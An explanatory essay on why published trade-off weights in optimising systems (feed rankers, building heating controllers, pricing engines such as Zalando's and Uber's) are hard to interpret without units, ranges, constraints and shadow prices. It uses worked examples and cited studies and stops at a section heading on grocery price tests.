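# Disclosing the trade-off weights inside deployed multi-objective optimising systems

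## Objectives, weights and the systems that use them

Many automated systems serve aims that conflict. A heating controller keeps a building warm while limiting its energy use. A social media feed promotes posts that readers are likely to reply to and demotes posts they are likely to report. An online shop's pricing software is designed to increase both profit and sales, which often call for different prices. Engineers usually settle such conflicts by giving each aim a numerical weight, and the system picks the option that scores best under those weights. Operators have rarely published the weights, although people choose them and they affect what other people pay, read and put up with. Whether operators should publish them is a question of public accountability, and the answer depends on some technical detail about what the weights do.

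In March 2023, Twitter (now X) released much of the code of its recommendation algorithm. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, judged that the most important thing Twitter revealed was the formula that weights likes, retweets and replies against one another. The formula was not in the code. Twitter changed the weights often and stored them elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately. It did not release the machine-learned models that predict what a reader will do. X released code again in January 2026, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers still found little in it to help them understand the platform. In August 2026 X published a new set of ranking weights, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). An operator can therefore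 publish much of its code without the weights that express its priorities, or publish the weights without the models whose outputs they multiply.

### The weighted sum

An optimiser is a system that chooses the action or ranking with the best score under a stated formula. Each quantity that its designers want it to raise or lower is an objective. With two objectives, the simplest formula is

score = w1·f1 + w2·f2

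where f1 and f2 are the values of the two objectives for a given option, and w1 and w2 are the objective weights. A quantity that the designers want to lower, such as energy use, enters with a minus sign.

Suppose a shop must choose between a 10% and a 30% discount on a coat. It expects the smaller discount to bring €50,000 of long-term profit and €100,000 of revenue, and the larger one €40,000 of profit and €130,000 of revenue. If profit has a weight of 1 and revenue a weight of 0.2, the smaller discount wins by 70 points to 66 (counting in thousands). If the weight on revenue is 0.5 instead, the larger discount wins by 105 to 100. The choice flips at a revenue weight of one third, because the larger discount brings €10,000 less profit and €30,000 more revenue.

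The ratio of the two weights is an exchange rate, the amount of profit the shop will give up for one more euro of revenue. Only the ratio affects the choice, since doubling both weights doesn't change the ranking of the options. The rate is easy to interpret in this example because both objectives are in euros. When one objective is in degrees and the other in kilowatt-hours, a weight means little without its units and the range over which its objective varies.

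### Options that no weights can select

Two more discounts make the example less tidy.

| Discount | Profit (€ thousand) | Revenue (€ thousand) | Score, revenue weight 0.2 | Score, revenue weight 1/3 | Score, revenue weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 100 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| 20% | 43 | 112 | 65.4 | 80.3 | 99.0 |
| 30% | 40 | 130 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 105.0 |
| 40% | 25 | 125 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 87.5 |

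The shop can rule out the 40% discount because 30% brings more profit and more revenue. Switching between any two of the other three options improves one objective and worsens the other. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

The 20% discount is on the front, but no weight selects it, because it needs a revenue weight above 0.58 to beat the 10% discount and below 0.17 to beat the 30% discount. On a graph of profit against revenue, it lies below the straight line between those two neighbours. At a revenue of 112, its profit is 43, while the line is at 46. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems of this kind, uses the standard terms "supported" for a point on the front that some set of weights selects and "unsupported" for a point that none does. The textbook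 *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that when the front curves inward along its whole length, a weighted sum reaches only the two extremes and none of the compromises between them.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that if all the weights are positive, the winning option is always on the Pareto front. The reverse, that every option on the front wins under some set of weights, is guaranteed only under convexity. This roughly means that for any blend of two achievable results, the system can achieve that blend or something at least as good. A list of separate discounts or posts may not meet this condition.

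Suppose the shop's managers want as much profit as possible while keeping revenue at or above €110,000. They will choose the 20% discount, which is sensible, but no pair of weights explains that choice, so they will have none to publish.

### Two other things called weights

The word "weight" has other meanings in the same systems, which makes a promise to "publish the weights" easy to misread.

The values f1 and f2 usually come from a predictor, a learned model that estimates, for instance, the probability that a reader will reply. If the predictor is a neural network, it contains many numbers that are adjusted automatically during training, which engineers also call weights, or parameters. Nobody chooses these numbers individually, and nobody can infer a priority from any single one. Some controllers are also neural networks. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*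 (2026), Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues trained heating controllers in simulation. Each network had roughly 73,000 learned parameters, while a single objective weight set the trade-off between comfort and energy use. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the model weights were missing from Twitter's 2023 release, but the engagement weights appeared in a README, the explanatory file that accompanies code.

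Feature importance measures how much a predictor's output depends on a given input, such as the age of a post or how often the reader has replied to its author. If the reader's history with the author matters most, that explains how the system forecasts replies, but not how much a forecast reply counts against a forecast report. An operator could double the objective weight on replies without changing the importance of any feature in the predictor.

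### Where the trade-off sits

A designer can put a trade-off in the formula the system applies when it runs, in the reward or loss used to train it, or in a hard constraint.

The run-time formula is the easiest to inspect and to change. At Pinterest, the image-sharing site, a "utility layer" multiplies the predictor's outputs by weights and adds them up. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, explain that staff can alter this layer without retraining the model beneath it. A weight published from such a layer is in current use, though the operator could replace it the next day. The equivalent in heating systems is model predictive control. The software repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the building and picks the plan with the lowest weighted total of energy and discomfort.

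In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the weights are part of that reward. Liebeskind and colleagues used a reward that subtracted the energy used and w times the departure from the comfort band, and trained separate controllers at twelve values of w from 0.02 to 2. Each finished controller is a network that turns temperatures and forecasts into a heat pump setting. Nothing in the network corresponds to w, so an engineer who wants a different trade-off has to train again. A published w would describe how the controller was trained, and an outsider could not find w by inspecting the controller.

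Training also introduces weights that don't reflect anyone's priorities. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026), a method for ordering recommendations, combines predicted engagement signals with manually set "business importance" weights, then trains a list-generating model to favour lists that score well. The software also learns a second set of weights, which balance the training errors according to how noisy each signal is rather than how important it is. The system in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) has no manually set importance weights. A neural network merges the predicted purchases, long views, likes and follows into one score, so the trade-off is spread through the network's parameters and the operator has no short list of weights to disclose.

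A hard constraint limits one objective while the system optimises another. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026) caps an unfairness index and maximises revenue within that limit. In its simulations, revenue rose as the cap increased from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. The number to publish is the cap, which implies an exchange rate between fairness and revenue even if nobody has written one down.

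In software, a hard constraint can be implemented as a very large weight. The simulated house of Liebeskind and colleagues had no cooling and sometimes started outside its comfort band, so no controller could keep it within that band at all times. Their "hard" predictive controller therefore used a penalty weight of 1,000. In the "hard" learning controllers, the weight was adjusted automatically during training and rose in every run to the maximum of 100 that the researchers had set. Compared with ordinary weighted versions at w = 2, the hard predictive controller used about 7% more energy and the hard learning controllers about 30% more. An operator who says that comfort is a constraint, with no weight to disclose, may still have one in the code.

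Limits and weights can also work together. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a system at YouTube in which operators set minimum levels for secondary objectives and software searches for the smallest weights that meet them. The software repeats the search regularly, for example daily. The minimum levels are the lasting human decision, and a list of the weights could be out of date within a day.

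### What the systems decide, and for whom

A building controller decides how much heat, cooling and fresh air to deliver, and when. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a Canadian campus building as its reference case. The controller there adjusts the hot water valve, the dampers that mix in outdoor air, and the fans that supply classrooms and offices. The engineers who build or install a controller generally set its weights. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for learning controllers, notes that suitable values depend on the equipment and the type of building, and that people often tune them by hand. Others may keep a default, such as the 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy and 0.4 for carbon in the reward that *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes. The people affected are the occupants, whoever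 pays the energy bill, and the wider public that bears the emissions. These formulas usually measure comfort by whether air temperature stays within a band, which is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality and lack of natural light each rated 9 out of 10 as influences on comfort, and uncomfortable temperature rated 8.

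A feed ranker decides which few items a person sees first. Pinterest's system starts from about 2,000 candidates for each request, predicts outcomes such as clicks and saves for each, and shows those with the highest weighted sums. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically choose the weights, guided by user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Zhou and colleagues say that changing the weights often takes weeks or months. In their newer system, software chooses two of the weights for each request from 49 permitted pairs, while staff control the setting that governs the choice. Shopping sites include commercial aims explicitly in the formula. *OneRank* (2026) gives the ranking score of the marketplace Shopee as the sum of three terms, for expected sales value, advertising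 revenue and relevance to the search. Feed weights affect readers as well as writers and sellers, who adapt to what the ranking rewards. Milli and colleagues quote leaked Facebook documents which say that European political parties felt a ranking change had forced them to make their messages more negative.

*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the pricing engine that the fashion retailer Zalando uses to set discounts during sales campaigns. For each article, the engine picks the discount that maximises long-term profit plus α times revenue, after returns and value-added tax. This is the formula from the coat example, with α as the weight on revenue. The software computes recommended discounts for several values of α, and business staff choose among them after comparing the expected profit, revenue and average discount. In 23 A/B tests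 across 12 markets, the new engine made about 6% more profit than the earlier mix of manual and algorithmic pricing, with sales and revenue at about the same level. Zalando also listed winning and keeping customers among its campaign aims, but used the revenue term as a proxy for this. The formula has no term for what buyers gain or lose from the resulting prices.

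## What a published weight means in a building controller

The simplest cost formula for a heating or cooling controller is

J = wE·(kWh) + wC·(degree-hours outside the comfort band)

where wE and wC are the objective weights on energy and discomfort. A degree-hour is one hour spent one degree outside the band, or half an hour spent two degrees outside it. A model predictive controller picks the heating plan with the lowest forecast J. In reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is that step's share of J with a minus sign. In both cases the exchange rate is wC/wE, in kilowatt-hours per degree-hour. If wE is 1 and wC is 0.9, the controller should spend up to 0.9 kWh to avoid one degree-hour of discomfort.

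### Units

Suppose an engineer switches this controller from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A difference of one degree Celsius is a difference of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, so every count of degree-hours becomes 1.8 times as large. To compensate, the engineer divides wC by 1.8, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.5. Every plan then has the same J as before, so the controller makes the same decisions. Someone who saw only the two published weights would conclude that the Fahrenheit version gives comfort a much lower priority.

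Some controllers square the temperature deviation so that large deviations count more heavily. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) uses such a penalty, so changing to Fahrenheit would alter the weight by a factor of 3.24 (1.8 squared). With a squared penalty, the energy the controller will use to remove a small fraction of a degree also depends on how far the room is outside the band. It will use about ten times as much when the room is 1°C outside as when it is 0.1°C outside.

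Scaling constants cause further trouble. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) is

r = −ω·λE·(power) − (1 − ω)·λT·(sum of temperature deviations)

where ω lies between 0 and 1, and λE and λT are constants that scale the two terms. It is tempting to read ω as energy's share of the total importance, but the exchange rate depends on all three numbers. With ω at 0.1 and both constants at 1, one degree counts as much as 9 watts if the formula measures power in watts, and as much as 9 kilowatts if it uses kilowatts. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) reports just these settings, a weight of 0.1 and two constants of 1, for a reward that also combines energy and discomfort.

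If a paper gives enough detail, a reader can work out the exchange rate between energy and discomfort. Liebeskind and colleagues divide energy use by a reference value of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day before adding w times the discomfort. Their simulated house has 192 square metres of floor, so the exchange rate is 4w kWh per degree-hour. Their weights range from 0.02 to 2, which gives 0.08 to 8 kWh per degree-hour. With the highest weight and an electricity price of €0.30 per kWh, the controller should spend up to €2.40 to avoid one hour at one degree too cold. Many people could say whether they agree with that trade-off, which almost nobody could do from "w = 2" alone.

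### Why importance needs a range

No one can say whether comfort is more important than energy without knowing how much of each is at stake. Most people would rather avoid a night at 10°C than save one kilowatt-hour, but would rather save 500 kilowatt-hours than avoid an hour at half a degree too cold. Decision analysis, the study of how to structure difficult choices, has dealt with this problem since at least 1976, when Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published their textbook on decisions with several objectives. Keeney later called ranking objectives by importance without stating their ranges the most common critical mistake. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another, which is an exchange rate.

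Swing weighting, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards set out in a 1986 textbook, asks people to judge how much it matters to move each objective from the worst to the best value in its range. Suppose the managers of an office are choosing weights for a cold January day. Depending on the plan, the building will use between 80 and 140 kWh and its occupants will have between 0 and 50 degree-hours of discomfort. The managers imagine both at their worst values and choose which they would rather move to its best. If they choose discomfort, that swing scores 100. If they judge the energy swing to matter 40% as much, it scores 40. Dividing by the ranges gives 2 points per degree-hour and two thirds of a point per kilowatt-hour, so the exchange rate is 3 kWh per degree-hour.

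British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, tells analysts not to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but safety should have a low weight if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

People find this adjustment hard. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reviews experiments that measured how far people changed their weights when the ranges changed, on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. In one set, people who rated importance directly scored 0.12, and those who used swing weighting scored 0.62. In Monat's example of what can go wrong, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares three cars priced between $15,900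 and $16,100. If the buyer rescales every attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points, and the most expensive gets 3.0, although it costs only $200 more and is better in every other respect. Correcting for the ranges would reduce the weight on price to about 0.18.

Monat would rather keep the importance weights and fix the ends of each scale in advance, at values the buyer considers terrible and excellent, regardless of what is for sale. This seems reasonable, but it too requires someone to state the ranges. The same issue arises whenever a controller's designers normalise its objectives. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) scores comfort, energy cost and carbon each on a scale from −1 to 0 and describes their weights as operator preferences, but whoever decides how cold a building must be to score −1 also sets the trade-off.

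Engineers often choose weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 reinforcement learning studies in which 68 reward structures had weights chosen this way. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) sets its comfort weight high so that the controller doesn't trade comfort for energy savings, but concedes that choosing weights "remains inherently heuristic".

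### Effective weight

The effective weight of an objective is how much it influences decisions. A simple measure is the objective weight multiplied by the objective's range across the available options. In the office example, wE = 1 and wC = 3. Suppose the controller chooses between two plans each day.

| Day | Plan | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (°C-hours) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild October day | Low heat | 10 | 2 | 16 |
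| Mild October day | Full heat | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Cold January day | Low heat | 80 | 50 | 230 |
| Cold January day | Full heat | 140 | 0 | 140 |

In October, energy varies by 20 kWh and discomfort by 2 degree-hours, so the effective weights are 20 for energy and 6 for comfort. The controller saves energy and leaves people slightly cold. In January, the effective weights are 60 for energy and 150 for comfort, the same ratio as the managers' 40 and 100, and the controller heats the building fully. The exchange rate is 3 kWh per degree-hour on both days. An occupant might expect comfort always to come first after reading only the managers' weights, or never to come first after observing the building only in October.

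The same arithmetic applies to rare events with large coefficients in feed ranking and to the blood-type rating scale in US lung allocation.

Effective weights also add up when objectives move together. If a formula has separate terms for energy cost and carbon, saving gas improves both, so neither weight alone shows how strongly the controller favours using less gas.

### What happens when the weight changes

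Liebeskind and colleagues tested their twelve weights on a simulated house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump, and measured energy use and discomfort over two-week periods outside the summer. At the lowest weights the controllers did not heat at all, and the house accumulated 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort. At w = 2 the predictive controller used about 415 kWh, and discomfort was 6.5 degree-hours. Most of the change came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. From 0.375 to 2, the predictive controller's energy use rose by 3%, while discomfort fell by a little more than half. The researchers conclude that a reported weight is informative only if the reader also knows where it lies relative to the range in which weights matter.

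The same weight also had different effects in different algorithms. The predictive controller started heating at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, and the learned controllers started at lower weights. The predictive controller planned only 24 hours ahead, which limited how much future comfort it could weigh against its current energy use.

A weight sets the most energy a controller should use to avoid a degree-hour, but the amount it actually uses can be much lower. Scaled up to the whole house, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour was 0.08 to 0.6 kWh for weights from 0.05 to 0.4, and up to 6.5 kWh at higher weights. Moving from the predictive controller at w = 2 to its "hard" version took about 13 kWh for each additional degree-hour avoided.

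Economists call this marginal cost the shadow price of a requirement. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, estimated it for the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition to write one controller that works in many simulated commercial buildings. The organisers score entries using published weights of 0.6 for comfort, 0.2 for energy cost and 0.2 for carbon. Chen and colleagues found a shadow price of about 0.15 for comfort, a quarter of its weight. When they rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.2, a controller that treated the comfort band as a hard constraint still did as well as the best weighted one. It started to lose only when the comfort weight fell below about 0.15. The best way to control these buildings is therefore much the same whether the comfort weight is 0.6 or 0.2.

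The shadow price differs from building to building, so a weight that works in one may not work in another. Chen and colleagues gave their predictive controller a comfort weight for each zone, in watts per degree, and compared several values with the hard constraint.

| Comfort weight (W per °C, per zone) | Score against hard constraint, 30 training scenarios | Score against hard constraint, 48 unseen buildings |
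|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | same | same |
| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |

At a weight of 3,000, the controller let comfort decline slightly in the training scenarios and abandoned it in almost every unseen building. The effect of the middle weight varied by climate, making the score 11.6% worse in Phoenix but no different in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. These results come from simulations of a controller that planned only five minutes ahead, but Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe poor transfer between buildings as a known problem with weighted formulas. According to *Building2Building*, defining the same trade-off across thousands of buildings with one set of weights is extremely challenging and perhaps impossible. The benchmark divides each term by a constant suited to the building so that a single energy weight can be used for all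 of them. Readers would need those constants to interpret the weight.

The effect of a weight also depends on the quality of the predictor. *Very Exciting* (2026) ran controllers in 32 buildings for a month with a weight of 10 on comfort and 1 on heating. The median score (lower is better) was similar when the controller forecast temperatures with a neural network (824) and with a linear model (863). But the upper quartile was 940 with the network and about 830,000 with the linear model, so with the linear model the same weights came with very poor control in at least a quarter of the buildings.

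After reinforcement learning, a controller may also make a trade-off far from the one set by the weights in its training reward. Chen and colleagues trained some controllers with the competition's own weights in the reward. After 3 million steps, these had about 13 times the comfort loss of controllers whose comfort weight rose automatically during training, and about 160 times that of controllers with a filter that replaced actions likely to breach the comfort band. There were only two runs of each kind.

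Shi and Jones avoid some of these problems by letting users set the amount of discomfort directly, as a budget in degree-hours. The controller relaxes the comfort band while discomfort is below budget and restores it when discomfort goes over. In simulations of the same Brussels house, a budget of 0.02 degree-hours per 15-minute step, or an average of 0.08°C outside the band, resulted in 0.0198 degree-hours of discomfort per step. A budget of 0.05 resulted in 0.0496. When Shi and Jones instead varied the weight in an ordinary predictive controller from 0.8 to 250, discomfort responded unevenly and varied more between runs. They also tried three budgets for six days each in an occupied Swiss home, where discomfort stayed near or below budget.

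A resident can understand such a budget more easily than a weight. The budget doesn't include the exchange rate, but the simulation results imply one, because moving from the tighter budget to the looser one saved roughly 0.4 kWh for each extra degree-hour. An average also doesn't show how the discomfort is spread over time, since many slightly cool hours can use up the same budget as one very cold evening.

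### Settings that people can already see

Building operators already work with something close to a visible weight. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, publishes standard control sequences in its Guideline 36. In a typical system, one fan supplies air to many zones, and a zone that isn't getting enough sends the fan controller a request. Each zone has an "importance multiplier", normally 1, that scales its requests. In an example from ASHRAE (2024), the controller lowers the fan pressure by 10 pascals every two minutes unless it has more than two requests. For each request beyond the second, it raises the pressure by 15 pascals, up to a limit of 37. If the only request comes from a meeting room with a multiplier of 1, the pressure still falls, but with a multiplier of 3 the request counts as three and the pressure rises by 15 pascals.

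A multiplier of zero makes the controller ignore the zone. An operator may have good reason to set it to zero, since one faulty zone can keep the fan at maximum and prevent any energy saving. But a zero multiplier also disables the guideline's alarm for zones with requests active more than 70% of the time, and the people who work in the zone may never find out. If the multipliers were listed on a noticeboard, they could see this without technical training.

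Home thermostats offer simpler controls. ecobee's *How eco+ is Maximizing Energy Efficiency In Over One Million Homes* (2020) describes a slider from one to five with which customers choose between comfort and savings when the electricity grid is under strain. The numbers rank the settings but have no units, so a customer can't tell from them how warm the house will get at level four. Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features* is more specific about its Seasonal Savings scheme, which typically changes the temperature schedule by up to 2°F or 1°C over three weeks. To work out the exchange rate between comfort and savings, customers would also need to know how much energy that change would save in their own home.

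### Whose comfort counts

A formula with one comfort term has to combine the experiences of everyone in the building. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) averages the temperature deviation over all zones. Under this rule, a building with eight zones gets the same score when one zone is 4°C too cold and the rest are fine as when all eight are 0.5°C too cold, though most people would barely notice half a degree. Squaring the deviations before averaging gives the two cases different scores, 2 and 0.25. The eight-zone reward quoted earlier adds up the deviations instead of averaging them, so the same comfort weight counts for eight times as much.

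*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a score in which each zone counts in proportion to the number of people in it, and one badly heated or cooled zone can dominate. Under the same published weight of 0.6, a crowded room therefore gets much more protection than someone working late alone.

People who share a room also disagree about how warm it feels, and no choice of weight can remove that disagreement. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) compared three ways of combining several occupants' estimated comfort into one number for the controller, and collected 697 votes on how warm or cold people felt afterwards. On average, no method brought more than 70% of votes to exactly neutral, although all three kept more than 86% within one point of neutral.

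Homes have the same problem, and often only one person controls the thermostat. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tunes a controller to an occupant's stated preferences, and tests it on two simulated occupants, one who cares only about the energy bill and one who cares only about comfort. If these two lived together, the controller's weight would depend on whose answers it received. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) points out that household members differ in health, daily routine and access to the controls, so a rule that looks neutral can distribute discomfort unequally. Separate settings for each zone make at least part of this inequality visible. Shi and Jones gave the two zones of a simulated apartment in Milan different discomfort budgets, and the zone with the larger budget had more discomfort.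 A tenant who saw both budgets could ask why their room had the larger one.

### What a readable disclosure contains

For the Brussels house with the predictive controller at w = 2, a disclosure that a resident could use might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Units | Electricity in kWh; discomfort in °C-hours outside the comfort band |
| Comfort band | Centred on 22.5°C; 0.5 to 3°C either side when people are home, 3 to 10°C when they are out |
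| Exchange rate | Up to 8 kWh to avoid one degree-hour |
| Range | From no heating and 2,390 degree-hours to about 415 kWh and 6.5 degree-hours in two weeks |
| Constraints | 15 kW heat pump; no cooling |
| Planning horizon | 24 hours |
| Whose comfort | One temperature for the whole house, home to a family of five |

Most of these entries are settings the operator already has. The range takes more work, because someone has to run the controller at several weights, in simulation or in the building. It is worth the effort, since without the range a resident can't tell whether a different weight would change anything.

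The constraints belong in the disclosure because they can protect interests that have no weight. The Smart Buildings Challenge gives no weight to fresh air, but its simulator keeps every damper at least 10% open and limits recirculated air to 70%. Someone who read only the three weights would think a controller could save energy by shutting off the ventilation.

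## Pricing engines and interests that carry no weight

A pricing engine may have no weight or constraint that protects customers. An operator like Zalando, whose formula counts only profit and revenue, could publish all its weights without mentioning customers.

### A weight on buyers

Suppose a seller pays €20 for each unit of a product and has 100 potential customers, who each want one unit. At a price of €p, it sells 100 − p units and makes a profit of (p − 20)(100 − p). Profit is highest at a price of €60, when the seller sells 40 units and makes €1,600.

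Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the actual price. Someone willing to pay €90 gains €30 when the price is €60. Over all buyers this comes to (100 − p)²/2, or €800 at that price. A seller that gave consumer surplus a weight of λ would maximise

(p − 20)(100 − p) + λ·(100 − p)²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = (120 − 100λ)/(2 − λ)

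| Weight on buyers (λ) | Price (€) | Units sold | Profit (€) | Consumer surplus (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.00 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.4 | 50.00 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 46.67 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 1 | 20.00 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 |

A seller that raised λ from 0 to 0.5 would give up €178, and its customers would gain €622. Near the profit-maximising price, small price cuts cost the seller little because new sales make up for most of the lost margin. At λ = 1, the seller values a customer's euro as highly as its own and charges only what the product costs, which leaves nothing to pay the rent.

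### Constraints that imply a weight

Suppose that λ is zero but a law or company rule caps the price at €50. The seller charges €50, as it would with λ = 0.4. Cutting the price by another €1 would cost the seller about €20 and benefit buyers by about €50, a ratio of 0.4. This is the shadow price of the cap, like the shadow price of comfort in the building competition.

The match between cap and weight holds only for one level of demand.

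| Demand | Price with no cap or weight (€) | Price with cap of €50 | Weight implied by the cap | Price with λ = 0.4 and no cap (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 70 − p | 45 | 45 | 0 | 38.75 |
| q = 100 − p | 60 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| q = 120 − p | 70 | 50 | 0.57 | 57.50 |

The cap protects buyers better than the weight would in a busy season, but it does nothing for them in a slow one, because the seller would charge less than €50 anyway.

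A competitor can cap the seller's price. If a rival sells the same product for €45, our seller can't charge more, which implies a weight of about 0.55 until the rival closes or raises its price. A seller that puts no weight on its customers may therefore treat them well, and in a competitive market most do so for this reason.

Buyers can also benefit from an objective that does not measure their welfare. Putting a weight of 0.5 on revenue, as in Zalando's type of formula, lowers the price in the original example to €56.67 and raises consumer surplus to €939. But revenue peaks at a price of €50, so no weight on revenue, however large, would push the price below that.

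### Influence without a weight

Customers influence the price even when λ is zero, because the seller has to predict how many of them a higher price would drive away. Suppose three groups would each buy 40 units at €60. Each extra euro loses the seller two sales in the first group, one in the second and half a sale in the third. The profit-maximising prices are €50, €60 and €80. Charging the third group €80 instead of €60 earns the seller another €200 and costs those customers €700, but the seller's calculation doesn't include their loss.

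People may be insensitive to price because they are rich, or because they have no good alternative. Software that maximised only a landlord's rental income would raise the rent more for a tenant who can't easily move, perhaps because of a child's school, than for one who can. The tenant's difficulty becomes a reason to charge more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, gave a similar example in a policy it proposed in August 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the FTC described a food delivery company that quotes higher prices to people whose data suggest they are less able or less likely to leave home.

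Someone who sees only a price of €50 can't tell whether the seller has λ = 0.4, is under a cap, or cares only about profit and has price-sensitive customers. The US House Oversight Committee (2026) raised a practical version of this problem in a letter to the FTC, writing that when prices change quickly, consumers find it hard to know whether a price reflects supply and demand or an algorithm's estimate of the most they would pay.

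Better predictions can hurt buyers without any change in the objective. If the seller in the first example knew exactly how much each customer would pay and charged that amount, it would sell 80 units and make €3,200, and consumer surplus would be zero. A weight of 0.5 on consumer surplus would not help, because each extra euro charged adds €1 to the objective as profit and subtracts only 50 cents for the buyer's loss. The same is true of any weight below 1. Requiring the seller to charge everyone the same price would give buyers back their €800, but it would also halve sales, because people willing to pay between €20 and €60 would not buy. No real seller predicts this well, but a weight that matters a good deal under a single price can still come to have no effect under individual prices.

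### Uber's fares and drivers' pay

Uber's UK pricing used to include a constraint that protected drivers. Passengers paid by time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 20% of the fare, later 25%, so drivers shared in any increase. Uber announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. The fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, based on location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

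Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Under data protection law, drivers can demand a copy of the records Uber holds on them, and 258 drivers shared theirs, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. The records included passengers' fares, which Uber had removed from drivers' weekly statements. The records had no trip identifier, so the researchers matched fares to payments by timestamp.

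Drivers still received 75% of the fare on average after the change, as Uber had said, but the median fell to 71%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Before its other costs, Uber's takings per driver for each hour on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Its takings could rise while its average share stayed stable because it took a larger percentage of expensive fares. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the two percentages average 25%, but it gets £17 from the two trips instead of the £12.50 it would get from a flat 25%.

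The effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, while a UK employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for a request. In the year after dynamic pricing was introduced, average hourly pay after inflation fell by 3% on Uber's definition (from £37.01 to £35.91) and by 14% on the tribunal's (from £22.20 to £19.06), before drivers' own costs such as fuel. If Uber's formula did give weight to driver pay, it would matter a great deal which definition it used. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so extra drivers on standby shorten pick-up times for passengers at little cost to the company. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

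Among 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The volunteers may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

They also trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, a model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, so what drivers had learned about when and where to work had probably lost much of its value. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so the new rule is evidently regular enough for an outsider with plenty of data to predict pay.

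This describes Uber's prices, but the objective behind them remains unknown. Uber may have kept the same objective after 2023 and pursued it without the constraint of a fixed commission, or it may have changed the objective too. Its chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", which doesn't specify what makes a price right.

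American evidence has the same gap. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects drivers' records for labour organisers, found an average fare of $24.71 between 2017 and 2024, 30% of which went to fees. As far as its researchers know, Uber doesn't publish when or where it changes its pricing models, so they could only report averages for the whole period. In July 2026, Consumer Reports (2026) asked the FTC to investigate Uber and Lyft after finding that both offered consumers markedly different prices.

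### Grocery price tests

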